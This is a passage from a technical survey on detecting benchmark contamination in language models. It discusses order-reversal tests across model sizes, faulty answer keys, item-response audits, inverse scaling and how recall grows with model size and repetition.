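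The close match is partly luck. The same calculation predicts 65% for Qwen2.5, where the test flagged only 48.21%, and 61% for the mixed set, where it flagged 57.59%. Real guesses are probably less stable or less independent than the calculation assumes. For Qwen3 on MMLU, it predicts 25%, which is less than the 31.80% flagged, so something besides guessing must contribute. Guessing among four options also can't explain the flags on TriviaQA and PopQA, which ask for short written answers. One possible cause is that the models happened to retain different facts from their training runs.

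The choice of models also matters, most of all on GSM8K, where the rate ranges from 3.79% with Qwen2.5 to 28.13% with the mixed set. Models from different developers have different strengths, so a single order fits them less well. The order may also have been wrong. Hu and colleagues state that they ranked the models separately for each benchmark, but one of their tables describes a single order for each type of task. GLM-4-32B was the best of the mixed set on MATH, with 89.28%, but third on GSM8K, with 92.65%. If they used the MATH order for both mathematics benchmarks, they ranked the third-best model on GSM8K as the strongest, and that mistake could have caused many of the flags.

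### Near ties

Two models with nearly the same score can still get very different items right. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that models of similar accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 66% of MMLU-Pro questions. Even among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. Some of these disagreements are between two wrong answers, so they don't appear in data that record only whether each answer was right. *MUSCLE* (2024) counted only the items that an old model got right and its replacement got wrong, and found more of them when the two models' scores were closer.

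Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B have the same score on GSM8K, so which items count as reversals between them is arbitrary. Each model solved the same number of items that the other missed. Qwen3-14B counts as the weaker model only because it is listed first, so the items that only it solved are reversals. If the order were switched, the items that only Qwen3-32B solved would be reversals instead.

On MATH, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores very slightly higher than the 8-billion model, and the 14-billion model very slightly higher than the 32-billion model. An auditor who ranks these models by size will find different reversals from one who ranks them by score, and neither order is clearly right.

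Collecting more answers per question does not settle such a ranking, because the benchmark contains only a limited sample of possible questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that guess on 100 true-or-false questions and score 50 and 52. Even if each model gave the same answers every time, neither would be better than the other. Wang's rule of thumb for judging the size of a gap is that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about √(A(1 − A)/N), where A is one model's accuracy and N is the number of questions.

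On MATH, this gives a standard error of about half a percentage point, while the models in the two misplaced pairs differ by 0.14 and 0.02 points. Of the Qwen3 family's 30 pairs of neighbouring models across the six benchmarks, five are less than two standard errors apart: the 0.6-billion and 1.7-billion models on GPQA, and the 4-billion and 8-billion models and the 14-billion and 32-billion models on both GSM8K and MATH. For pairs like these, an auditor can run the order test with both orders and keep only the items that the test flags both times. A reversal between models that are far apart, such as the 1.7-billion and 14-billion models, doesn't depend on how the nearly tied models are ordered.

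### Fewer models

Leaving out the closest neighbouring models would avoid most ties, but it also changes which items the test flags. Hu and colleagues kept the weakest and strongest Qwen3 models and one of the four in between, still with 20 answers each, and compared the test's decisions with those from all six models. The ranges below cover the four possible choices of middle model.

| Benchmark | Same decision with three models |
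|---|---|
| GPQA | 65.6–75.7% |
| MMLU | 79.2–84.2% |
| TriviaQA | 81.7–83.2% |
| PopQA | 88.4–90.3% |
| MATH | 93.4–93.8% |
| GSM8K | 93.9–94.8% |

As in the comparison of 5, 10 and 15 answers, agreement is high on MATH and GSM8K mostly because the test flags so few of their items. On GPQA, removing one of the middle models changed 7% to 17% of the decisions.

Adding models also seems to help more than adding answers per model. On every benchmark except GPQA, six models with five answers each (30 per item) matched the full test about as well as three models with 20 answers each (60 per item), or better. A family with only three released sizes is therefore a poor basis for flagging individual items, however many times an auditor samples each model.

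## Reversals caused by faulty questions, and what wrong keys reveal

Faulty questions cause some reversals. A wrong answer key denies credit to models that solve the question. If two options mean the same thing and the key accepts only one, the score depends on which wording a model picks. A model also loses credit if it interprets an ambiguous question differently from the key's author.

A scoring program can also reject a correct answer because of its form. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, describe a GSM8K question about the cost of popsicles and ice cream bars. The answer is seven dollars, but the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", even though the question gives prices with two decimals.

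### Faults behind flagged items

Hu and colleagues explain one flagged item from each of their six benchmarks. For five of these items, the table shows how many of each Qwen3 model's 20 answers the grader marked right.

| Item | Fault | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, stapled reports | Wrong key | 6 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MMLU, name of a fallacy | Equivalent options | 20 | 0 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
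| TriviaQA, cocoa producer | Wrong or outdated key | 19 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPQA, leftover hydrogen | Duplicate options | 19 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| PopQA, genre of *My Family* | Ambiguous title | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 18 |

The order-test statistic D is 81 for the stapling question, 127 for the cocoa question and 150 for the fallacy question, compared with about 11 for the invented leaked item that only one model recalled. A very large D therefore does not suggest that memorization is the more likely cause. Hu and colleagues chose these questions as illustrations, so these examples do not show what share of all flagged items is faulty.

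The MMLU question is about which fallacy a person commits by supporting a claim with irrelevant information. Option C is "irrelevant conclusion" and option D is "ignoratio elenchi", the Latin name for the same fallacy. All 120 responses were C or D, so every one was correct, but the key lists only C. If the key were D instead, the counts would be 0, 20, 0, 1, 20 and 19, which also break the order.

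The TriviaQA question asks which African country produces the most cocoa. The key is Ghana, and the grader does not accept Ivory Coast. The three largest models answered Ivory Coast every time. Hu and colleagues cite industry figures that put Ivory Coast first in 2006–07 and 2016–17. The two smallest models gave Ghana in 39 of 40 answers. They may have memorized the key, or they may have guessed wrongly because Ghana is a well-known cocoa producer.

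The GPQA item lists the correct volume of hydrogen, 200 mL, as two options, but only one earns credit. The smallest model chose the credited copy 19 times out of 20, while the 14-billion-parameter model never did. The PopQA question gives only the title *My Family*, which belongs to both a British sitcom and a 1995 drama film. The answer key refers to the sitcom, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model mostly answered "drama" or "comedy-drama".

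### Recall or misreading in the stapling problem

The GSM8K item looks most like memorization, because one small model gives the keyed answer almost every time and the larger ones never do. The problem is to find how many reports Vince staples if he staples 30 every 15 minutes from 8:00 AM until 11:00 PM. That is 120 reports an hour for 15 hours, or 1,800. The three largest models gave 1,800 in all 60 of their answers. The key is 360, because the published solution includes only the three hours from 8 AM to 11 AM.

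Qwen3-1.7B answered 360 in 19 of 20 attempts. It may have memorized the published answer or made the same mistake as the person who wrote the solution. The mistake is easy to make, since subtracting 8 from 11 gives three hours. The 0.6-billion-parameter model also answered 360 six times, and the 4-billion-parameter model three times. We can't tell from the counts alone which explanation is right, but misreading seems more likely because it doesn't require a difference in exposure between models that probably shared most of their training data.

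Reading the model's working also would not show whether it reproduced the published solution or misread the times. In either case, it would write that Vince worked for three hours.

A better test changes the end time to 10:00 PM, which makes the correct answer 1,680. A model that subtracts 8 from 10 gets two hours and answers 240, while a model that repeats the stored answer, or the stored step of three hours, still answers 360. Changing the stapling rate would be less informative, because a model that remembered only the three-hour step would give the same answer as one that misread the time.

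The auditor should also write new problems whose working hours run past noon. If Qwen3-1.7B makes the same mistake on those, it can reach 360 without memory. If it solves them and fails only on the published question, recall becomes much more plausible. Hu and colleagues identified the faulty key but did not report such a test.

Another option is to give the model the first part of the question and ask it to continue. However, the question is only two sentences long, and *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites an argument that short passages cannot show whether a model memorized the text or the text was just predictable.

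### Audits that search for faulty items

Several research groups use response patterns to find faulty questions rather than memorized ones. Their results indicate how often a strange pattern is caused by a faulty question instead of memorization.

Truong and colleagues assume that a single ability determines how well models do on a benchmark. Models that solve one item should then tend to solve the others, so no two items should be negatively correlated. An item with a wrong key breaks this pattern because the models marked wrong on it are the ones that do well on the other items. For each of nine benchmarks, the researchers used results from 40 to 91 models to estimate each item's average correlation with every other item. Reviewers with suitable expertise then examined the 50 most suspicious items per benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had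 real flaws.

One flawed item came from AIR-Bench, a safety test. The prompt is a slang request for a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. Models that took the word literally wrote about birds and scored better because they produced no ethnic stereotype. A weak model can therefore outscore a stronger one by misunderstanding the question.

Scoring faults were especially common in the GSM8K results that Truong and colleagues used. They found that about 30 of the first 100 items were invalid, 93% of them because of the grading. Such faults can also distort model rankings. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before an earlier team revised the benchmark and the second-highest afterwards. An auditor ranking models by the unrevised scores would have mistaken a strong model for a weak one.

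Hardy and colleagues screen items with a signed isotonic coefficient, which becomes negative when success on one item goes with failure on another. It ranked a known bad item as more suspicious than a good one 91% of the time on high-school mathematics, 87% on GSM8K and 86% on five MMLU subjects. Ordinary correlation did so 89%, 87% and 87% of the time, so the new coefficient is clearly better only on high-school mathematics.

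All these figures may be somewhat too high, because the lists of faulty items came partly from the audit by Truong and colleagues, whose reviewers looked at items that a correlation method had already flagged. Faulty items with normal-looking response patterns were less likely to be listed.

#### Fitting a rising and a falling curve

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports a larger audit, which used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Most of the items came from preference benchmarks, which show a model two or more responses to a prompt and ask which is best. The key is the response that the benchmark's authors labelled as best.

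They first estimated each model's ability, using only items on which success went with higher accuracy elsewhere. With the abilities fixed, they fitted two versions of the PSN-IRT curve to every item. In one version the ceiling d is 1, so success approaches certainty as ability rises. In the other d is 0, so success falls towards zero. An item's score is

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, a measure of how well the curve fits the answers. A positive score means that the falling curve fits better.

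The score was positive for 874 items. GPT-5.4 read arguments from strong models on both sides, then judged whether each label was correct, wrong or a matter of taste. Leaving out matters of taste, 95% of the 200 highest-scoring items had wrong labels. Across all 874 items, 81% of the labels were wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% for items the method did not flag.

The judge is a strong model, so it may make the same mistakes that led other strong models to disagree with a label. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but that does not rule out mistakes common to all of them. Land and Bikel also read every item with a score above 0.05 themselves, except those from GPQA, which require specialist knowledge.

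The method depends on having many models. The table shows the share of wrong labels among the 100 highest-scoring items when Land and Bikel used smaller sets of models that still covered the full range of ability.

| Number of models | Wrong labels in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

With seven models, simply counting how many missed the keyed answer did slightly better, at 75%. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. An auditor with only one family of six models should therefore take the list of suspicious keys from a larger set of results, if one exists.

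A curve can fall even when the key is correct. Six of the 165 GPQA items had positive scores, although two independent experts had confirmed every answer. Land and Bikel treat these six as false alarms and suggest that weak models guessed while strong ones chose the same plausible wrong option. Guessing is right about 25% of the time on such a question, so the stronger models would do worse even though no model had memorized the key.

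### Wrong keys as evidence of recall

Wrong answer keys make reversals harder to interpret, but they can also help reveal memorization. A model that reasons well should disagree with wrong keys, so one possible explanation for frequent agreement is that the model memorized them.

The strength of this evidence depends on how easily a model could reach the wrong answer by itself. Let q be the chance that a model gives the keyed wrong answer without having memorized it, and let m be the chance that a model which has memorized it uses the stored answer. A match is more probable under memorization by a factor of

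(m + (1 − m)q)/q

Suppose m is 0.5. If the wrong answer is arbitrary and q is 0.01, a match is about 50 times as probable with memorization as without it. If q is 0.25, as with a random guess among four options, the factor is 2.5. If q is 0.5, because half of all unexposed attempts contain the same natural mistake, the factor is 1.5.

Matching the wrong key of 360 on the stapling question, or Ghana on the cocoa question, is weak evidence of memorization because a model could reach either answer by mistake. Repeating the question adds little, since a model that consistently misreads times will do so on every attempt. Matching many unrelated wrong keys is stronger evidence.

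Land and Bikel found another GSM8K error, with a more arbitrary key. The question is how many apples Marin and Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the key is 150, which would be right if Nancy ate one apple a day. A model that writes 150 without seeing any options has probably either memorized the key or made a very odd mistake. The multiple-choice version is much less useful because 240 is not an option, so every model has to choose a wrong number.

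The wrong key must also have been public, and for one MATH item in the study by Hu and colleagues, it was not. The problem uses a box around a number to mean how many divisors that number has, and asks for the number of divisors of a product. The product is 12, so the answer is 6, as the published solution states. But the program that prepared the data took the last boxed number in the solution, 12, as the key.

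Five of the six Qwen3 models gave the wrong key, 12, in at least 17 of 20 attempts. They are unlikely to have memorized it, because it came from an error in the researchers' processing. The models probably stopped one step too early. Qwen3-32B answered 6 every time and got no credit. A model that had memorized the published answer would also have failed. Models can therefore agree almost perfectly with a wrong key without having memorized it.

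#### Rescoring after a correction

An auditor can apply the same reasoning to a whole benchmark by correcting its key and rescoring the old responses. Philippov and colleagues argue that a model repeating the published labels of their word-meaning test should lose accuracy on the items whose labels changed. They call the result "evidence, not proof". It concerns only memory of the labels, since a model may also have learned the correct usage from its training data.

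The way an auditor finds wrong keys can bias the test. Philippov and colleagues used a panel of models to help choose the 363 items that people reviewed. Audits by response pattern also depend on strong models disagreeing with the key. If most strong models had memorized a wrong key, they would give the keyed answer and the item would look normal. The audit would then miss the items that could reveal the most widespread leaks. Human review of a random sample would avoid this problem, but people would have to check more items for each error found.

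Benchmark authors could instead create such evidence on purpose. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) suggests planting canaries (recognizable markers) in an answer key to make it possible to detect afterwards that a model retrieved the key during a test. A few arbitrary wrong answers in a published key could similarly reveal memorization. Benchmark authors would need to keep a private list of these answers and leave those items out of the official score.

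### A reward model that agreed with wrong labels

Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with wrong labels unusually often. On preference items that the audit flagged as mislabelled, it chose the labelled response 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. It also ranks high on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, one of the preference benchmarks in the audit.

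A model picking at random between two responses would agree with half of the labels. We would expect the 38% figure from models that usually identify the better response when the label is wrong. The 40-point gap is too large to be a general tendency of reward models, and Land and Bikel found no similar gap on factual multiple-choice questions.

Contamination is one possible cause. Skywork trained the model on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, which overlap with the sources that benchmark authors use. Skywork has not released the training data for this version, so Land and Bikel could not search it for the flagged items.

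The developer may also have over-optimized the model for these benchmarks without training on their items. If the developer repeatedly chose the version with the best benchmark score, it would favour versions that agreed with the labels, including the wrong ones. Public benchmarks can also influence the synthetic preference data that developers generate for training.

The remaining possibility is that the model learned a rule similar to the one that produced the labels. Many of the wrong labels follow a pattern. About two thirds of the 874 flagged items come from RM-Bench, which pairs responses of different lengths and styles to test whether a model prefers style to substance. In its hard version, the supposedly better response is short and the worse one is long and carefully formatted. For a request about how to make escargot, the response labelled better was a one-sentence summary, and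 the rejected one was a full recipe with measurements and an oven temperature. A model that had learned to prefer short answers would match this label without having seen it.

RM-Bench also makes several items from each original pair of responses, so an error in the pair carries over to all of them. A single learned rule or memorized pair could therefore produce many agreements. The 78% figure is based on fewer independent cases than there are items.

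Land and Bikel conclude that response data alone cannot separate contamination from over-optimization, and they treat the result as a reason to inspect the training data. Contamination is not clearly a better explanation for the agreement than the alternatives. A useful next step would be to divide the wrong labels into those that follow a rule, such as favouring the shorter response, and those that are arbitrary. For example, one prompt requests a program in the Shakespeare Programming Language, but the labelled response contains code in a different language, Brainfuck. High agreement on arbitrary labels would be harder to attribute to a learned preference for short answers.

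New preference pairs made by RM-Bench's rule after the model's release would also help, because the model could not have memorized them. If the model still agreed with wrong labels on these pairs, that would suggest it had learned a rule, through either over-optimization or ordinary training. If it no longer agreed with them, memorization of the original items would become more likely.

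## Reversals on tasks where larger models do worse

On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones even if no model has seen the questions, which researchers call inverse scaling. In one example from *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The correct answer is 4, but a model that ignores the new definition answers 3.

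In U-shaped scaling, accuracy falls as models get larger and then recovers. One test item with this pattern describes a man who is offered a bet with a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5. He takes the bet and wins, and the model must judge whether he made the right decision. The correct answer is no, because the bet loses money on average. The prompt first gives ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so a model could learn from them to judge a bet by its outcome.

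The table shows the accuracy of four sizes of Google's PaLM model on these two tasks and a third, as reported in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Each item has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine (new meanings for symbols) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Hindsight Neglect (bets) | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
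| Memo Trap (altered quotations) | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |

On the bets, the smallest model scores 27 points higher than the next smallest, but it does no better than chance, so luck is enough to explain its correct answers. The reversal occurs because the larger model makes the same mistake on most of the items.

### Causes proposed by the Inverse Scaling Prize

All three tasks come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. It received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. The organizers ran the entries on models that contestants could not test and paid people to check a sample of the answers. The checkers agreed with at least 98% of the sampled answers on every winning task, so wrong answer keys do not explain the declines.

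McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

- **Strong priors.** A larger model relies more on what it learned in training and less on the prompt, as with the redefined π.
- **Unwanted imitation.** People often reject valid arguments such as "If John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet." A model may learn this mistake from human text.
- **Distractor tasks.** One item asks what a beagle is not a type of and offers "dog" and "pigeon". A model that can answer the easier question without "not" chooses "dog".
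- **Misleading examples.** The examples in the prompt are correct but suggest a wrong rule, as with the bets.

These are explanations of observed trends, and the contest did not test them separately. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. With PaLM included, performance was U-shaped on six of the 11 tasks, falling and then rising with model size. It still declined on four tasks and improved throughout on one. They speculate that small models cannot do either the distractor task or the real one, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and the largest can ignore it.

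The declines also depended on the prompt. With one worked example that included step-by-step reasoning, the largest PaLM model's accuracy on the negated questions rose from 40.0% to 89.0%. These figures come from models that are several generations old, but the causes of the declines could still apply to a current family of small models.

### When the larger model recalls the wrong text

In some of these tasks, memorization causes the larger model's error rather than the smaller model's success. In one Memo Trap item, the model has to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". A model that has memorized the proverb continues with "fonder" and gets the item wrong. McKenzie and colleagues found similar declines in nearly every series of models, and GPT-4 scored below all the GPT-3 models.

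The earlier rule that recall must fall with size for a correct key to produce a reversal assumed that the recalled answer was right. Suppose instead that a model gives the familiar answer whenever it recalls it, and otherwise solves the item with probability g. If the familiar answer is wrong for this item, the chance of success is

P = (1 − m)g

Using the earlier values, in which recall rises with size, the six models' success rates are 0.05, 0.09, 0.14, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.075. Success falls among the largest models because their added recall lowers it more than their added ability raises it. An auditor who concluded from this drop that the smaller models had memorized more would be wrong, since the larger models have the higher recall.

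This can happen on ordinary-looking questions if they resemble well-known ones. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed a condition in each of 215 simple puzzles. In one original, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other, and the question is when they meet. In the changed version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% on the original text puzzles and 22.7% on the changed ones.

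However, a large loss of accuracy does not always cause a reversal. Across the models tested on the text puzzles, scores on the original and changed versions correlated at about 0.72, so stronger models still tended to do better on the changed puzzles.

The order reversed on some of the 57 image puzzles. GPT-4o scored higher than the smaller GPT-4o mini on the originals (87.0% against 70.5%) but lower on the changed versions (14.7% against 30.5%). When the prompt said that the questions contained no errors and should be taken literally, the two models scored 26.3% and 26.7%, so part of GPT-4o's deficit may have come from treating the changed condition as a typo. The reversal was smaller for Qwen2.5-VL, where the 72-billion-parameter model scored 37.2% and the 7-billion one 41.4%. That is a difference of only two or three puzzles, and the larger model scored higher with the literal prompt.

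A model can also recall a method instead of an answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trivial questions that look like famous paradoxes. In one, the model reads about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and must say how many rooms there are. The models often named the paradox and applied its complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant puzzles to the prompt, probably because these made the paradox harder to recognize.

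### Opposite trends for easy and hard items

Standard benchmarks may contain similar trends that average scores hide. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) grouped multiple-choice questions by difficulty and tested 56 models. As training compute increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends partly cancelled out, so overall performance stayed flat until both groups began to improve.

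They found this pattern on six sets of questions, including MMLU, arithmetic and Persian-QA (questions in Persian), but not on ARC, HellaSwag (a test of choosing plausible continuations) or a test of understanding abstract narratives. On those three, performance improved steadily for most groups of questions but stayed flat for the easiest and hardest groups of ARC and HellaSwag.

Wu and Lo's measure of difficulty probably exaggerates the contrast. They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct option, and defined an item's difficulty by the average score of the smaller models. A model that divides its probability evenly among four options scores −0.56 on every item. If slightly larger models develop arbitrary preferences for certain options, the items on which those preferences happen to be right count as easy and the others as hard. The groups'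 curves then separate even if the models have learned nothing about the subject.

When Wu and Lo scored answers by plain accuracy, the rise and fall on the easiest questions remained, but accuracy on the hardest groups dropped to nearly zero and stayed there instead of recovering. An auditor with only right and wrong answers would therefore mainly see the temporary decline on the easiest questions.

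One of Wu and Lo's examples asks which of four products comes from cacao seeds. Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters assigned probabilities of 0.37, 0.71 and 0.32 to "chocolate". The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so different exposure cannot explain why the middle model did best. Wu and Lo chose the example to illustrate the trend, so it does not show how common such cases are.

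### Overlong reasoning

A large model may also reach the right answer, then replace it with a wrong one as it continues to reason. Gema and colleagues tested this by inserting irrelevant mathematics into the middle of questions such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer.

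Researchers sampled five responses from DeepSeek-R1 to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest. This does not prove that length caused the errors, because a model may write more when its reasoning goes wrong. When the researchers controlled the reasoning budget instead, DeepSeek-R1 did not show the same decline.

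These experiments vary the length of reasoning within one model. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (April 2026) connects length to model size. It tested 31 models on 1,485 questions from five benchmarks, with one greedy answer per model and question. It called a question inverse if models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion by more than five percentage points on average. It excluded questions that nearly all models got right or nearly all got wrong. Of the 1,485 questions, 115 (7.7%) were inverse.

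#### The size of the gap

On the selected items, the small models averaged 66.1% and the large ones 41.5%. An appendix gives 78.9% and 49.5%. Both comparisons use the same answers that were used to select the items, so both exaggerate the small models' advantage.

If ten small and ten large models each had an even chance of answering every item correctly, the small models would lead by more than five percentage points on about 41% of the items by luck alone, and their average lead on those items would be 21 points. The study's large models were better overall, so fewer items passed the threshold than in this example, but luck would still affect which ones did. A fair estimate would require selecting items with one set of models and measuring the gap with another.

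The comparison may also depend heavily on one model family. The paper mentions 11 large models, but it lists only four with at least 70 billion parameters, and all four are Llama models.

#### Shorter answers

The study then tested three small and four large models on the 115 items, varying the instructions. With the original prompts, the small models scored 84.4% and the large ones 40.2%. When the prompts asked for brief answers, the large models rose to 66.5% and the small ones fell to 81.3%, so the gap shrank from 44.2 to 14.8 points. The large models' median response fell from 197 tokens to 78.

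| Benchmark | Inverse items | Small models' lead, original prompt | Small models' lead, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The large models overtook the small ones on GSM8K and on MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Those results come from only 24 items. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, brevity made almost no difference.

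Some of the improvement would probably have occurred with any new prompt. The study selected items on which large models had done badly, partly through bad luck, so their scores should rise somewhat in a fresh trial. The small models' scores should fall somewhat because they had benefited from good luck on the same items. They fell by only about three points, so luck is less likely to explain the large models' whole 26-point gain.

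The brief prompts also changed the format of the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the original prompt did not ask for a letter, while the brief one asked for the letter and one sentence of explanation. The grader marked a response wrong if it could not find an answer, and responses were limited to 512 tokens. A large model that knew the answer could therefore be marked wrong because it gave a long response that never stated the answer clearly. In a check of 200 random responses, the grader extracted 98.5% of answers correctly, but extraction failures could be much more common among questions selected because large models failed them.

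Asking for only the answer reduced the gap further, to 7.8 points. But the large models then scored 61.7%, lower than with brief explanations, so some reasoning helped.

#### The argument against memorization

The study gives three reasons to reject memorization as the cause. Depending on the benchmark, 89% to 100% of the models' responses to a question were unique. The responses also varied in length more than would be expected of memorized text. Long, faulty reasoning was the most common type among the 100 large-model errors classified.

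None of this rules out that the models recalled the final answers. Two models can recall that the answer to a problem is 360 and write different explanations for it. We would also expect 31 different models to vary in wording and length even if all of them had memorized the answer key. The classification of errors covers the large models' failures, so it doesn't show whether the small models recalled their correct answers.

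The study also found no significant association between its signs of contamination and inverse items (p = 0.23). This is weak evidence that contamination and inverse items are unrelated if those signs cannot reveal recalled answers.

The large models' improvement with shorter answers is better evidence that something other than missing knowledge caused their errors. It does not show how the small models succeeded. A short answer may even make recall easier, because it leaves less room for reasoning to lead the model away from a memorized answer. The brevity experiment is therefore evidence that overlong or badly formatted answers cause some reversals, but it does not rule out memorization on any particular item.

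### Vision-language models

Larger models can also do worse when they write very little. In *On the Limits of Scale* (October 2026), Saxena, Suglia and colleagues tested 19 models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2) on questions about images. They turned off extended reasoning and asked for only an option letter or a short answer.

They grouped the questions by the benchmarks' own categories, such as jigsaw puzzles or organic chemistry. For each pair of models in a family, they counted the questions in a category that only the smaller model answered correctly and subtracted those that only the larger one did. They counted a pair as a case of inverse scaling if the category had at least 20 questions and the difference was at least five. Of 10,434 comparisons, 375 (3.6%) met this standard.

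These cases involved 171 combinations of a model family and a category. In 87% of them, accuracy both rose and fell as model size increased, instead of falling steadily. That percentage does not apply to all curves, because it covers only combinations already selected for a reversal.

Small categories make such curves hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues note that a difference of five questions is 25 percentage points in a category of 20 questions, but only 0.45 points in one of 1,109. A five-question difference can also arise by chance. If two equally good models disagree on 15 questions, the smaller one will lead by at least five about 15% of the time. Only 133 of the 375 cases had a p-value below 0.05, before correction for the number of comparisons. Saxena and colleagues treat these p-values as exploratory because they used the same data to select the cases.

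Some results are too large to dismiss this way. On 150 jigsaw questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model scored 84%, while a 30-billion model scored 60%, though the 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time and is arguably the smaller of the two. The 4-billion model also beat an ordinary 32-billion model by 22 points, and Molmo 2 showed a similar drop from its 4-billion to its 8-billion model.

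Reversals were rare when Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest model in each of the three families with more than two sizes. They found nine in 666 comparisons.

Saxena and colleagues also repeated the test, asking the models to reason step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero, but 96 of the 375 cases remained. As in the brevity study, selection probably explains part of the change. Faulty questions explain some cases too, since human reviewers judged about 16% of 127 sampled reversed questions to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. The researchers could not rule out that exposure to the benchmarks differed with model size. They suggest the larger models may have seen more of the questions, which would usually hide a reversal instead of causing one.

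### How these cases differ from isolated recall

A small model that has memorized one question should outperform larger models only on that question and close variants, whereas on tasks with inverse scaling it outperforms them on a whole type of item. An auditor can therefore compare a flagged item with others that require the same skill, such as following a new definition or ignoring irrelevant numbers. This comparison is not enough if a whole section of a benchmark has leaked, because a small model could have memorized all of it.

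New items of the same type provide a better test and are easy to write, for example by redefining π as 583 and asking for its first digit, or by altering another proverb. If the larger model still does worse on items written after both models were trained, the smaller model cannot have succeeded by memorizing them. If the larger model does better on the new items, it becomes more plausible that the smaller model recalled the original, though other tests are needed.

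Isolated recall is also a less likely explanation when the same reversal appears in unrelated model families. Saxena and colleagues found 13 categories with reversals in at least three of their four families, and reasoning about several views of a scene reversed in all four. For memorization to explain this, small models from several developers would have to recall answers that larger models in the same families did not. But wrong answer keys can produce the same agreement, so someone still has to read the questions and check their answers.

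## Memorized items that leave no reversal

The order test can flag items that no model memorized, and it can also miss items that models did memorize, because their answers stay in order. This probably happens mainly when every model in a family saw the item and the larger ones recall it better. Success then still rises with size, as in the earlier example where recall rose from 0 to 0.9. Experiments in which researchers added test questions to the training text suggest that this is the usual outcome.

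### How recall grows with size and repetition

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the widest range of repetitions. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to ten copies made little difference to the share of problems a model solved. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies and reached their ceiling at the highest counts. These gains came from recall. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the 344-million-parameter model solved at most 0.04%, however many copies it was trained on.

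With the same number of copies of the test set in their training text, larger models improved more at predicting the text of the test solutions, even though the copies were a smaller share of that training text. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 21% of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's. An accidental leak would normally be a far smaller share than either. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and copy count, so some of the differences between sizes may come from the random seed.

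Much smaller doses have an effect in larger models. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each model has a standard version and a "perturbed" version, whose training text also contained test questions, book passages and biographies. The researchers randomly chose how many times to insert each text, from 0 to 256. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

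In the perturbed models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter model at the same number of copies, and its memorization was measurable with fewer copies.

Memorization grew more slowly with the number of copies when the training text had 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. A large model that trained on much more text than its smaller relatives might therefore recall a leaked item less well than they do. But in the experiment with MATH, the largest model gained more than the smallest even though it trained on ten times as much text, so the extra text may not cancel the advantage of size.

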